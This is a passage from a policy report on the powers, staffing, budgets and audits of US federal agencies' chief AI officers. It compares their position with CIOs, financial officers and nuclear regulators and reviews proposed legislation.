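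The second job can also give the official powers that the AI post lacks, such as the CIO's right to refuse a contract. If the benefits department can afford only one strong official, it might do better with a CIO who takes AI seriously than with a full-time AI officer whom nobody has to obey.

The most obvious drawback of holding two jobs is lack of time. Ariga said of his own experience that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". AI officers at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that a full-time role would have benefits, because questions from Congress, auditors and the press were already straining people with two jobs. Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses in 2026. An AI officer there who could spare one day a week, or about 50 days a year, would have roughly half a day a year for each use, even with no new systems or press inquiries.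 The officer could delegate much of the reading, but M-25-21 does not allow waiver decisions to be delegated.

GAO and Congress had already warned CIOs against taking on too many duties. About half the CIOs in the 2011 review had extra titles or duties, such as deputy chief of staff, and they generally said the extra work complemented their main job. That may be true, since a deputy chief of staff hears about plans early, but busy executives could be expected to defend holding a second title.

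Combining the jobs has another drawback, which appears only when the person leaves. McCord was both CIO and AI officer at Homeland Security, so when he left, the department lost the official who could refuse an AI contract and the official who could refuse a waiver at the same time. Housing and Urban Development had the same problem when the person who held both jobs there moved to the Interior Department. It has a new CIO, but the roster does not show whether he also took on AI. An agency that separates the jobs would usually still have one of the two officials to brief the other's replacement.

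Dual-hatting therefore makes the most sense at a small agency with few high-impact systems, or where the other job brings real authority and a capable deputy does most of the AI work. It is hardest to defend at departments such as Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, which have dozens of high-impact uses and are large enough to pay a full-time officer.

### What the officers know about AI

Many AI officers are not experts who can judge a model quickly, so holding two jobs matters more. Of the 80 officers in the Stanford study, 45 had identifiable technology experience outside government, fewer had worked specifically on AI, and three had doctorates in computer science. One AI officer felt that the interagency council of AI officers had too little real knowledge of AI.

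A degree is a crude measure, and there was no public information about the degrees of 14 of the 80 officers. Experience in cybersecurity or data management, which most of them had, helps with some of the questions in an impact assessment. An officer also needs to know how an agency makes decisions, and a newly arrived scientist may not. The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint someone from outside government. It chose Mayer, a professor of computer science and public affairs, who left after about a year.

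A generalist officer needs staff who can test a model and judge whether its error rate is acceptable, but few agencies have budgeted for them.

### What agencies budgeted

About 65 percent of agencies did not specifically request AI money in their fiscal 2025 budgets, according to Wang and colleagues. Those that did sought an average of $270,000 for the AI officer's staff and operations. That average excludes the Defense Department, which requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

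An agency can pay for AI oversight from its general IT budget, so a missing request does not prove that the AI officer had no money. The fiscal 2025 budget was also uncertain, and agencies had to prepare their requests around the time OMB was finishing its first AI memo. But $270,000 would cover the salary and benefits of perhaps one senior specialist, who would have to help compile the inventory, find independent reviewers and answer questions from program offices before testing any models. In its 2024 compliance plan, the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Two-thirds of the 42 agencies with such plans identified barriers to the responsible use of AI, and shortages of money and skilled people were among the most common.

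Comparable budget figures for later years are hard to find, but a Deloitte survey of chief data officers gives some idea of staffing, since 30 percent of respondents were also their agency's AI officer in 2025. Fifty-seven percent of respondents had five or fewer full-time staff, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The share who named money as a top need fell from 88 to 67 percent, possibly because other problems had become more urgent.

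Those percentages come from about 23 people, around seven of them AI officers, because only 12 percent of the 189 officials surveyed responded, according to GovCIO Media & Research. A few different responses could have changed the results substantially. The direction of the results is still believable, because the government was cutting staff throughout that year. Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, which co-sponsored the survey, thinks data officers have coped with extra roles by spending less time with companies and the public. An AI officer who did the same might hear less from the people a system harms.

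Money does not help if the agency can't hire. In GAO's 2018 review, 23 of the 24 CIOs called hiring a challenge. They blamed slow procedures, uncompetitive salaries and their own lack of involvement in interviews, as MeriTalk reported. Surveys in 2004, 2011 and 2016 had found similar problems. Agencies now have to compete with AI companies for people who can test language models.

### Three people at the Pentagon

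The Defense Department has far more AI money than any other agency, so it is a good test of whether a large budget leads to well-staffed oversight. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) examined the department's "Responsible AI" program, which is meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy. The chief digital and AI officer sets the policy and provides tools and training, while the armed services and defense agencies carry out the policy. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

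*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions that month. The staff were not supposed to review all 378 AI uses themselves, but even the guidance and training would be a lot of work for three people.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that a 2023 memo had authorized the 10 jobs, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The summary also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete as of April 2026.

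A working council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that working together would have helped to solve problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it built its oversight structure. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter setting how often it must meet, so the meetings could easily lapse again.

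Nine of the 10 services that the auditors surveyed had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But the survey covered just one AI use at each service, and a body set out in written guidance may not have examined any system. The Marine Corps said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on its classified networks, where some of the riskiest military AI is likely to run.

The auditors recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. It may have trouble estimating how many people it needs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, and the report's recommendations on this were still open in May 2026.

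The office once requested $435 million, so it could presumably have paid seven more people. The vacancies suggest that filling these jobs was a low priority. A larger appropriation for AI would not change that unless Congress reserved some of it for oversight staff.

### After the workforce cuts

The 2025 cuts at civilian agencies hit many of the specialists the government had just recruited. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that agencies had posted about a quarter of their AI-specific job listings since the start of 2024. Many of the people hired were still on probation in February 2025, which made them much easier to dismiss. Firings and resignations reduced the federal workforce by about 250,000. The General Services Administration also closed 18F, a team of technologists that helped other agencies build and buy software.

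Some of the departing staff had spent years persuading agencies to experiment responsibly. An agency can replace a programmer faster than it can replace someone program managers already trust.

Gaps remained more than a year later. The Department of Energy's June 2026 organization chart, *Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), shows a CIO in place but no principal deputy, no deputy for cybersecurity and no deputy for records, privacy and compliance. Acting officials ran several other parts of the office. An AI officer there who wanted a second opinion on a system's privacy risks would have found the most relevant senior post vacant.

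The cuts also affect the employees who are supposed to check an AI system's output. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Will reports that Rojas blamed a lack of staff and contract support, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore".

Rojas wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to have as few privileges as possible. He would let them run without a person only where an agency had analyzed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored the tools continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the CIO at Customs and Border Protection, instead favored keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

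Rojas has a point about routine work. If an agent installs software updates overnight, a tired employee who approves each one adds little safety, and limits on what the agent can access may add more. For high-impact AI, however, M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight unless the AI officer grants a waiver. A shortage of reviewers is not among the permitted grounds for a waiver, although an agency might argue that hiring them would unacceptably impede critical operations.

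Continuous monitoring is also a weaker substitute for human review in a benefits program than on a computer network. It can detect an agent that opens a file it has no permission to read. It is much less likely to detect that the fraud score has cut off an eligible person with a rare condition, because that case may look the same as a correct suspension in the system's records.

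## Promoting technology and policing it from the same office

Under M-25-21, AI officers are responsible for both spreading AI through their agencies and overseeing the safeguards on high-impact uses. Those tasks can conflict, but giving them to two officers would not guarantee better oversight, because an office's ability to test and fix systems is separate from its desire for more of them. An officer whose only task is to restrain technology may do little more than file documents that nobody acts on, while an office that promotes technology may have the agency's best testers.

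| Office | Its task | What its oversight has mostly produced |
|---|---|---|
| CIO | Supplies technology and controls its cost and risk | Approvals, risk ratings and security reports, with direct control of some systems |
| Privacy officer | Limits harm from the use of personal data, with no duty to spread technology | Assessments and notices, some of which changed a design |
| AI officer | Spreads AI and oversees safeguards for high-impact uses | Inventories, plans and written findings, with little public evidence of testing |

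### What the House scorecard graded

In November 2015 the House oversight committee began grading the 24 CFO Act agencies, usually twice a year, on how they manage technology. GAO helps to compile the grades. On the first scorecard two agencies received a B, five a C, 14 a D and three an F. By September 2024 the grades were 13 As, ten Bs and one C, for the Energy Department, according to *Scorecard 18* (2024).

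The committee's detailed file for *Scorecard 18* (2024) gives the calculation behind each category.

| Category | Basis of the grade | Agencies with an A |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental development | Share of software projects that the agency affirms it is delivering in small parts | 17 |
| CIO evaluation | Share of major investments that the CIO has rated in the current or previous fiscal year | 23 |
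| Cloud computing | How many of five purchasing requirements the agency met, by GAO's count | 8 |
| Modernization fund | Whether the agency has a flexible fund for replacing old systems, and whether the CIO controls it | 12 |
| Cybersecurity | Average of an inspector general's assessment and an executive branch progress score | 8 |
| Telecommunications | Share of services the agency has moved off expired contracts | 13 |

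Most of these categories measure whether an agency has adopted a procedure. None measures whether its projects finish on time or work for the people who use them. For instance, NASA's CIO had rated all 11 of the agency's major investments below medium risk, while the CIO at Housing and Urban Development had rated all six of that department's at medium risk or above. Both agencies received an A, because the grade depended only on whether the CIO had filed the ratings. VA also received an A for this, though GAO later found that its CIO had understated risks.

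The scorecard changed what CIOs paid attention to. Federal News Network's *‘Historic’ FITARA scorecard shows record 13 agencies earned A’s* reports that nine more agencies earned an A for CIO evaluation than on the previous scorecard. Carol Harris of GAO attributed the gain to the category's inclusion on the scorecard, and said CIOs "had not been paying much attention to it" before. But that attention did not last at every agency, as the out-of-date ratings in GAO's 2026 audit show.

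The incremental development grade has a similar weakness because agencies certify their own projects, according to *FITARA score 14*. The Committee on Oversight and Reform's *COR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2020) says committee staff chose which subjects to grade partly because the data were generally public and regularly updated. This is a sensible way for a small staff to grade 24 agencies, but it favors subjects on which agencies already collect data.

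Changes to the grading categories could also move an agency's grade more than any change in its technology. Health and Human Services and the State Department each went from a B in September 2023 to a D in January 2024 and an A in September 2024. Between the B and the D, the committee added cloud computing and CIO evaluation and stopped grading data centers, where nearly every agency had an A, according to MeriTalk's *Agency IT Grades Slump on 17th FITARA Scorecard*. The Department of Labor's *OCIO's Commitment to Ongoing IT Modernization* cites GAO's view that scorecards from before and after the change were not directly comparable.

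### Did better grades mean better systems?

Supporters of the scorecard cite the money agencies saved. At a 2022 U.S. House hearing, Representative Connolly, who co-wrote FITARA, credited agencies with better project outcomes and $24 billion in savings since the scorecard began. By September 2024 the total was $31.4 billion. But the scorecard's figures are savings and avoided costs that agencies have identified since 2012, more than two years before FITARA became law. Health and Human Services alone accounts for $7.2 billion. Closing several thousand data centers, which is easier to verify, saved about $5 billion from 2016 to 2022.

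On the day Connolly celebrated the record grades, GAO's Kevin Walsh told the same audience that savings had plateaued. He also reported that 17 high-risk investments should have been reviewed in the previous three years, but only nine had been, and none of those reviews met FITARA's requirements. Agencies had spent $300 million on these investments in fiscal 2023. Two months later, GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) found that OMB was not following any of the law's three requirements for high-risk investments.

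VA's overall grade that September was a B. Its health records project kept getting more expensive, and in September 2026 a House committee voted to subpoena the contractor, Oracle. Will (2026), in *House committee votes to subpoena Oracle after fiery hearing on VA's*, reports that members of both parties were angry that the contract's ceiling had risen, because Oracle's chief executive had told Congress four years earlier that the company would not raise costs. One project can't discredit a whole scorecard, but this is one of the largest technology projects in the civilian government, and the grade gave no warning of its rising cost.

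The grades may have helped CIOs more than they helped projects. Jason Gray, then CIO of the US Agency for International Development, said FITARA had given him "a voice at the table". Ann Dunkin, the Energy Department's CIO, said the law had given CIOs more insight into their departments. Dunkin's praise is more persuasive because her department had just received the lowest grade. A proper test would compare late and failed projects at agencies with high and low grades, but the scorecard doesn't include those figures.

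Congress also has to keep paying attention. By early 2024, roundtables had replaced the usual hearings, and Connolly blamed a lack of Republican support, according to Government Executive's *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing for IT acquisition reform* (2024). Wakeman reports that Representative Walkinshaw wants the incoming House majority to bring back the scorecards as part of rebuilding government after DOGE.

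### Annual security reports

Security reporting covers the systems themselves more directly. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and the 2002 law before it, agencies report on their security every year, and an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates it. Inspectors rate each agency's program on a five-level scale and generally consider level 4 effective.

The 2024 scorecard averaged the inspectors' results with scores from the executive branch's own cybersecurity progress report. An inspector's score of 100 in the table means level 4.

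| Agency | Inspector general's mark | Progress report score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 95.7 | 92.2 | A |
| Social Security Administration | 71.9 | 97.5 | B |
| Treasury | 72.9 | 69.7 | C |
| Veterans Affairs | 60.9 | 95.1 | C |
| State | 60.0 | 96.1 | C |
| Transportation | 54.2 | 87.6 | C |

The progress report gave the higher score at 18 of the 23 agencies with both figures, and was about 12 points higher on average. The two sources measure different things, and the inspectors' marks are from fiscal 2023, so some agencies may have improved by the time the committee collected the other scores in September 2024. Still, eight of the ten agencies with a C would have scored below 70 on the inspector's mark alone. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores* reports that grades were lower than usual in 2022, when some of the security data was missing.

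Information security remains a problem across the federal government after two decades of annual reports. GAO has listed it as a government-wide high-risk area since 1997. Bracken (2026) reports in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* that inspectors credited the IRS with some improvements but warned that the remaining weaknesses could leave taxpayers' data vulnerable.

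A month later, the Federal Reserve's inspector general also found the central bank's security program ineffective. Bracken (2026), in *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations*, reports that the inspector general blamed decentralized IT, recommendations the bank had not addressed, and changes in the evaluation method. A change in method can lower a rating even if security has not worsened.

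Even so, AI oversight would benefit from copying the annual inspection by inspectors general, who don't work for the CIO. The reviewer that M-25-21 requires works for the agency and may see a system only once.

### What agencies put in their AI plans

AI officers' main planning document is the compliance plan, in which an agency explains how it will follow OMB's memo. Only five of 40 agencies published the plans that a 2019 executive order required, but by October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they used no covered AI. Wang and colleagues scored the 42 plans then available against 18 criteria they reconstructed from OMB's template.

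| Content of the plan | Plans, out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An internal AI governance body | 37 | 88% |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Steps to make the inventory complete | 21 | 50% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| A new or larger AI team | 12 | 29% |
| Details of how the generative AI safeguards work | 9 | 21% |

Agencies wrote most often about what is easiest to create. An agency can set up a governance body by issuing a memo and scheduling meetings, but it needs engineers to build a safeguard. The study scored only what agencies wrote, and OMB did not require a plan to cover every subject, so some agencies may have had safeguards they did not describe.

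The safeguards agencies did describe also varied in how much they depended on people. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, which protects data even if an employee has never read the policy. The State Department required a human to review everything generative AI produced, which works only if reviewers have enough time.

These plans date from the Biden administration. Agencies have since had to write new plans under M-25-21, and the missing safeguard entries in the 2025 inventory are a better check on the new plans than another count of topics. A more specific plan does not guarantee results either, since the Defense Department left nearly half the tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI unfinished four years later.

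### From managing risk to advocating AI

From the start, the AI officer's job included promoting AI. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi 2024), a study for the National Fair Housing Alliance, lists the 21 duties in Young's memo. Ten concern coordination, four promote innovation and seven manage risk. One of the four innovation duties was to advocate AI's benefits inside the agency and to the public. But the risk duties were demanding, and included running a program to identify dangerous uses and setting up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

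In April 2025 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Vought's two memos recast AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The White House called the previous administration's approach "risk-averse" and promised to hold agencies accountable for AI through their existing IT process, without new layers of approval. That process has the weaknesses auditors found in CIOs' approvals and risk ratings.

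Under the fact sheet, AI officers kept their policing role. They were to promote lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI, which is a reasonable division in principle. MeriTalk judged that the new memos had largely the same goals as the old ones. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought they kept the core requirements but questioned how faithfully agencies would carry them out.

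What the government measures may influence AI officers more than the wording of their duties. The fact sheet requires agencies to assess the maturity of their AI adoption, so an officer who gets ten systems running will have progress to report. The officer's refusals may leave no record. Denford and colleagues conclude that AI officers are now judged mainly on successful implementation. They infer this from policy documents and officials' careers, not from performance reviews, but it is consistent with what agencies have to report.

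### The case for one office

People bring projects to an office that can help them. A manager who runs an anti-fraud program in a benefits department has good reason to call an AI officer who can find data, money and a vendor, but may put off calling one who can only object. Many privacy officers do not hear about every system that needs an assessment.

But combining the roles does not solve this problem. Purchases bypassed even VA's CIO, who had both promotional duties and a dedicated appropriation. A combined office probably hears about more projects than a separate one, but it still needs a purchasing rule to catch the rest.

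Builders may also take criticism more seriously from someone who has built systems. One AI officer told Wang and colleagues that an insider appointed to the role can use existing relationships and knowledge of the agency. Builders can also reject their own systems, as VA did when it retired its survey tool for detecting suicidal thoughts after paying to develop it.

The most practical argument for keeping both jobs in one office is the budget. The average request for a civilian AI office in fiscal 2025 would pay for perhaps one senior specialist, so splitting the office would leave little for either half. A combined office can also move money from a bad project to something better.

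### The case against it

An officer who has promised the secretary 20 new AI systems will find it harder to reject one of them. After months of arguing for a system, the officer may sincerely believe it is safe enough. CIOs' optimistic risk ratings are the best evidence of this tendency, though some of those ratings were out of date.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, or CDAO, describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI. The 2026 milestones on its website include a million users and nearly 40 million prompts for its generative AI platform, and a drone program that went from development to use in 90 days. None of the milestones involves correcting or stopping a system. The office also lists trust among its three priorities and promises secure and responsible systems, but it left most of the positions in its responsible AI program vacant, partly because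 of its reorganization.

It is harder to show that the 2025 change in mission led AI officers to approve more risky systems. The share of AI uses that agencies labeled as having a serious effect on rights or safety fell between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. But at about the same time as he changed the mission, Vought also changed the definition of these uses and which official applies it, and agencies added many new uses. Any of these changes could have lowered the share.

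### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic American example of one body promoting and regulating the same technology. Under a 1954 law, the commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and also licensed the plants for safety. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, but the director and the promoters still worked for the same commissioners.

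By the early 1970s, critics of the Atomic Energy Commission, including some of its own safety experts, thought it was too lenient about reactor accidents. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission's licensing procedures fell short of the National Environmental Policy Act. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moving energy research to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

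The reorganization did not immediately change the regulators, many of whom had come from the old commission. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced them and that they had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In later decades the industry complained that a regulator with no stake in new reactors was too slow to license them. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

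The nuclear split is a better argument for separate AI oversight in the long run than for dividing today's AI offices. The new regulator had its own statute, the power to refuse a license, and engineers who could check a reactor design. It also regulated mostly outside companies, whereas an AI officer has to police colleagues. If an agency moved its AI officer's policing duties to a new office now, that office would have only the limited powers in M-25-21 and perhaps one employee. It would face no pressure to promote the fraud score, but it could not discover that the score was wrong.

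### What an office must be able to test

An AI officer's approval is worth something only if the office could have found a reason to refuse. For a system like the fraud score, it needs people who can do the following:

1. **Build a test that includes the people most at risk.** They need real or realistic claims with known correct answers, and enough claims from people with rare conditions.
2. **Test the system together with its users.** They could slip known false accusations into a caseworker's daily files and count how many the caseworker catches.
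3. **Compare it with the existing process.** A score that wrongly flags 5 percent of claimants might be an improvement or a disaster, depending on how many the department wrongly flags now.
4. **Repeat the test when the model changes.** A fixed set of claims, kept from the vendor, would reveal whether a new version decides the same cases differently.
5. **Investigate results after deployment.** Staff could fully investigate a random sample of suspensions, including those that nobody appealed.
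6. **Turn the system off safely.** The department has to be able to pay eligible people without the score, and should practice this before it depends on the score.

The first ability requires more than a large sample. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has a rare condition and the model wrongly flags a fifth of the people who have it. A random sample of 5,000 claimants would include about five people with the condition. With exactly five, there is roughly a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that the model flags none of them and the test misses the problem. The overall error rate would not reveal it either, because these mistakes add only 0.02 percentage points. If the testers deliberately collected 100 claims from people with the condition, they could expect about 20 wrong flags.

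Few AI uses need all of this. A tool that drafts meeting notes needs only a short trial and an attentive user. But if a system can stop someone's disability payments and nobody in the agency can run these tests, the AI officer has no sound basis for certifying a pilot that suspends anyone's payments.

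## Proposals to give agency AI officers stronger powers

Reformers often cite chief financial officers as the most successful of the chief officers, and much of that success comes from the yearly audit of their agencies' accounts. AI officers face no comparable audit. The main bills to strengthen their position would write the job into law but would not create a yearly audit or let the officer veto purchases.

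### What the yearly audit did for financial officers

A financial officer's main product is the agency's financial statement, which has a standard form and a deadline. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the agency's inspector general audits the statement or hires outside auditors to do it. The auditors check a sample of transactions and publish an opinion. A clean opinion means the statement is fair in all material respects under accepted accounting principles. If the records are too unreliable to judge, the auditors issue a disclaimer, meaning they can't give an opinion.

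In fiscal 1996, only six of the 24 CFO Act agencies received clean opinions. More than 20 did in fiscal years 2011 through 2020, but the number had fallen to 15 by fiscal 2025, according to GAO. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Management* counts 16 for that year, with one opinion still pending.

The long improvement is stronger evidence that the audit works than that the financial officer does. A secretary can ignore a financial officer's advice in private, but a failed audit is public and recurs every year until someone fixes the records. Financial officers' responsibilities also vary enough between agencies that GAO still wants to standardize them, while auditors ask much the same questions at every agency.

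The Defense Department also has a financial officer and a yearly audit, but it has failed all eight of its department-wide audits, from fiscal 2018 through 2025, with a disclaimer of opinion each time. Publicizing the failures evidently brings change slowly when Congress will pass the department's budget anyway. Congress has ordered the department to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028.

Even a clean audit opinion is a modest achievement. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that auditors examine only a fraction of transactions and can miss fraud. An agency can also accurately record a payment that went to the wrong person. According to GAO, in fiscal 2025 the government reported an estimated $186 billion in improper payments, and 13 of the 24 agencies reported significant weaknesses in their information system controls.

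### What an audited AI statement would contain

An AI equivalent would need the same parts as a financial audit, and agencies have only some of them.

| Part of the audit | For money | For AI | What agencies have now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Every account | Every high-impact use, and every listed use that officials decided was not high-impact | A yearly inventory with gaps |
| Common measure | Accepted accounting principles | Agreed tests for each kind of use | No universal tests |
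| The agency's claims | Balances and costs | How often the system errs, and for whom | Impact assessments, mostly unpublished |
| Outside check | Auditors trace a sample of transactions | Auditors rerun the tests, redo a sample of decisions and search contracts for unlisted AI | Occasional GAO reviews |
| Verdict | A published opinion | A published opinion on each system sampled | None |

For the benefits department's fraud score, the statement would give how many payments were suspended, how many were later restored, and the error rate for people with rare conditions. Auditors would have claims specialists decide some of the suspended cases again. If the department had not kept the records, the auditors would issue a disclaimer. This would be more informative than today's blank inventory entries because someone outside the department would have tried to find the answer.

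Auditing AI differs from auditing accounts because AI errors can't be totaled the way dollars can. One opinion can cover a whole department's accounts, but Veterans Affairs could run 89 of its 90 deployed high-impact AI systems perfectly and still do serious harm with the last one. Auditors would therefore have to judge systems one at a time, probably starting with those that can stop a payment or lead to an arrest.

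### The bills in Congress

Two bills from the last Congress took different approaches. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, concerned the agency AI officer. According to Congress Docket's *AI LEAD Act* (2023), the Senate committee formally reported the bill in September 2024, more than a year after approving it. The docket records no floor vote.

Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act in June 2024 to create a framework for managing the risks of AI that agencies buy and use, according to Mintz's *Senators Introduce Bill for AI Procurement and Use by Federal Agencies* (2024). The bill would have required agencies to classify their AI uses by risk and to test and monitor systems throughout deployment. Government Executive (2024) reports that it would also have required contracts to cover data ownership, civil rights, privacy and the reporting of harmful incidents. Those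 terms could have helped the benefits department more than giving one of its officials a new title. But the bill did not reach the Senate calendar until December 16, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*, and that Congress ended less than three weeks later.

In April 2026 Representative Ted Lieu and four colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a long bill that includes most of the AI LEAD Act nearly word for word. (A 2025 Senate bill also called the AI LEAD Act is unrelated.) The table compares Lieu's bill with the current OMB memo.

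| | M-25-21 | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the post | OMB instruction | Act of Congress, but temporary |
| Role in purchases | Advises | Takes part in reviews and has a "significant role" |
| Role in budgets | Advises | Gives "input" and has a "significant role" |
| Governance board | Vice-chair | Chair |
| Waivers of safeguards | AI officer decides | No provision |
| Removal | No special limit | No special limit |
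| Information for Congress | None from the officer | Agency heads report the appointment and the officer's other duties; GAO reviews the officers within two years |
| Testing standards | None for AI purchases in general | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes them after a study |

Lieu's bill would give AI officers the same "significant role" in planning and budget decisions that FITARA gives CIOs, but not the right to approve contracts that CIOs also have under FITARA. The bill would help with seniority by requiring AI officers at the largest agencies to rank above grade 15. It also asks agencies to choose a full-time employee where practicable, but a CIO who spends only one day a week on AI would meet that requirement.

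The bill's expiry clause would undo much of the benefit of a statute. OMB must issue a new directive on AI leadership within five years, and the provisions on AI officers lapse 90 days later. Nothing in those provisions stops OMB from issuing the directive early, so a White House that found the officers inconvenient could end their statutory status without Congress, which is roughly what it can do today with the memo. The earlier House version, recorded in AGORA's *AI LEAD Act* (2024), has the same clause.

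The bill is unlikely to pass soon. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists no action since the House sent it to seven committees the day it was introduced. PYMNTS (2026) notes that each committee would have to approve its own part, that little time remains on the calendar, and that some sections could conflict with White House priorities. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

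Narrower proposals might have better prospects. A House bill from May 2026 would require agencies to use NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk, according to Congress Docket's *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (November 2026) reports on a proposal that also includes safeguards for federal AI agents.

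None of these bills would give the AI officer the five powers that follow. Each power has some precedent in an older office or in audits of that office.

### Approval of contracts

CIOs have had the right to approve IT contracts since FITARA. An AI officer with the same right could have refused to approve the anti-fraud program's contract until the score had passed a test on claims from people with rare conditions. The vendor, still competing for the work, would have had a strong reason to cooperate.

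The main drawback is the time reviews would take. If a department bought 100 AI products a year and each review took two days, one reviewer would spend about 200 working days on them. Program managers would also object to delays, and an anti-fraud manager could fairly say that more improper payments get through every month a new tool is held up. Congress could reduce both the review time and the delays by requiring approval only for purchases likely to involve high-impact AI.

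But that limit would make the veto easier to evade, and evasion is a more serious objection than delay. The manager could describe the score as an aid to caseworkers, order it as an extra feature on an existing contract, or accept the vendor's description of it as ordinary software. CIOs, whose veto covers all IT, still missed most of the contracts in GAO's 2018 sample. An AI officer's veto would cover a category harder to recognize than IT.

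The most promising remedy builds on the approval number that the Agriculture Department's contracting officers need from the CIO's office before they invite bids. If managers also had to state on the request form whether the product would help make decisions about people, a yes could automatically send the purchase to the AI officer. A manager could still lie, but an inspector general could later find the signed false answer.

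### A separate budget line

The Department of Veterans Affairs has a dedicated appropriation for IT, but its offices still made purchases without going through the CIO when they used other money. Giving an AI officer control of all AI spending would probably fail in the same way, especially since vendors now add AI to products that agencies buy for other reasons.

A smaller budget line that pays only for the officer's own staff and tests is a better proposal. To test the fraud score, the officer could pay claims specialists to assemble 100 cases from people with rare conditions and work out the correct decision in each. The officer would not have to ask the anti-fraud program to fund a test that might end its own project.

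The amounts are small. Civilian agencies requested an average of $270,000 for an entire AI office in fiscal 2025. If each person cost that much, a team of six would cost about $1.6 million a year, and teams at all 24 CFO Act agencies would cost about $39 million.

Money alone might not produce the testing teams, as the seven empty jobs in the Pentagon's responsible AI program show. Congress would have to reserve the budget line for testers and require agencies to report vacancies. A more lasting problem is that program offices could start to expect the AI officer to pay for testing. If the officer's budget covers every test, the anti-fraud manager has little reason to budget for monitoring after deployment, when the score may start to change. It would be sensible for the program to pay for routine monitoring and the officer to pay for checking the results.

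### A fixed term or a notice of removal

The Homeland Security privacy officer has no fixed term, but a Secretary who removes the officer must tell Congress why. A similar rule could matter in the benefits department if the AI officer refused to waive the appeal process and the secretary gave the title to someone else a week later. The new officer could still grant the waiver, but members of Congress would know to ask about it.

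The rule would have to cover loss of the title as well as dismissal, and it would not address posts that agencies leave vacant or fill with acting officials.

A notice has almost no drawbacks, but a guaranteed term can keep a bad officer in the job, and it raises a constitutional problem that became much harder in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress may not stop the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, so officials who exercise part of that power must answer to the President, and they do so only if the President can remove them. The Court explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent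 that had protected the commissioners.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. AI officers have no comparable history to support similar protections.

Agency heads choose AI officers, so if Congress made the post a constitutional office, its holder would probably be an "inferior officer", someone whose superior reports directly to the President. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal. It had previously allowed such protection for some of them in two cases, and had described that exception as covering officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority."

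Under that description, an AI officer who only writes reports might qualify for protection from removal, but one who can block contracts and grant waivers looks much more like an official exercising executive power. Congress might therefore have to choose between giving AI officers stronger powers and making them hard to remove.

A notice requirement is legally safer, because the secretary can still remove the officer. But Congressional Research Service analysts think the ruling raises doubts about whether Congress can impose even removal procedures on inferior officers. They also think it could affect civil service protections, the main job security career AI officers have now. A notice requirement also depends on the President's willingness to follow it. In January 2025, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

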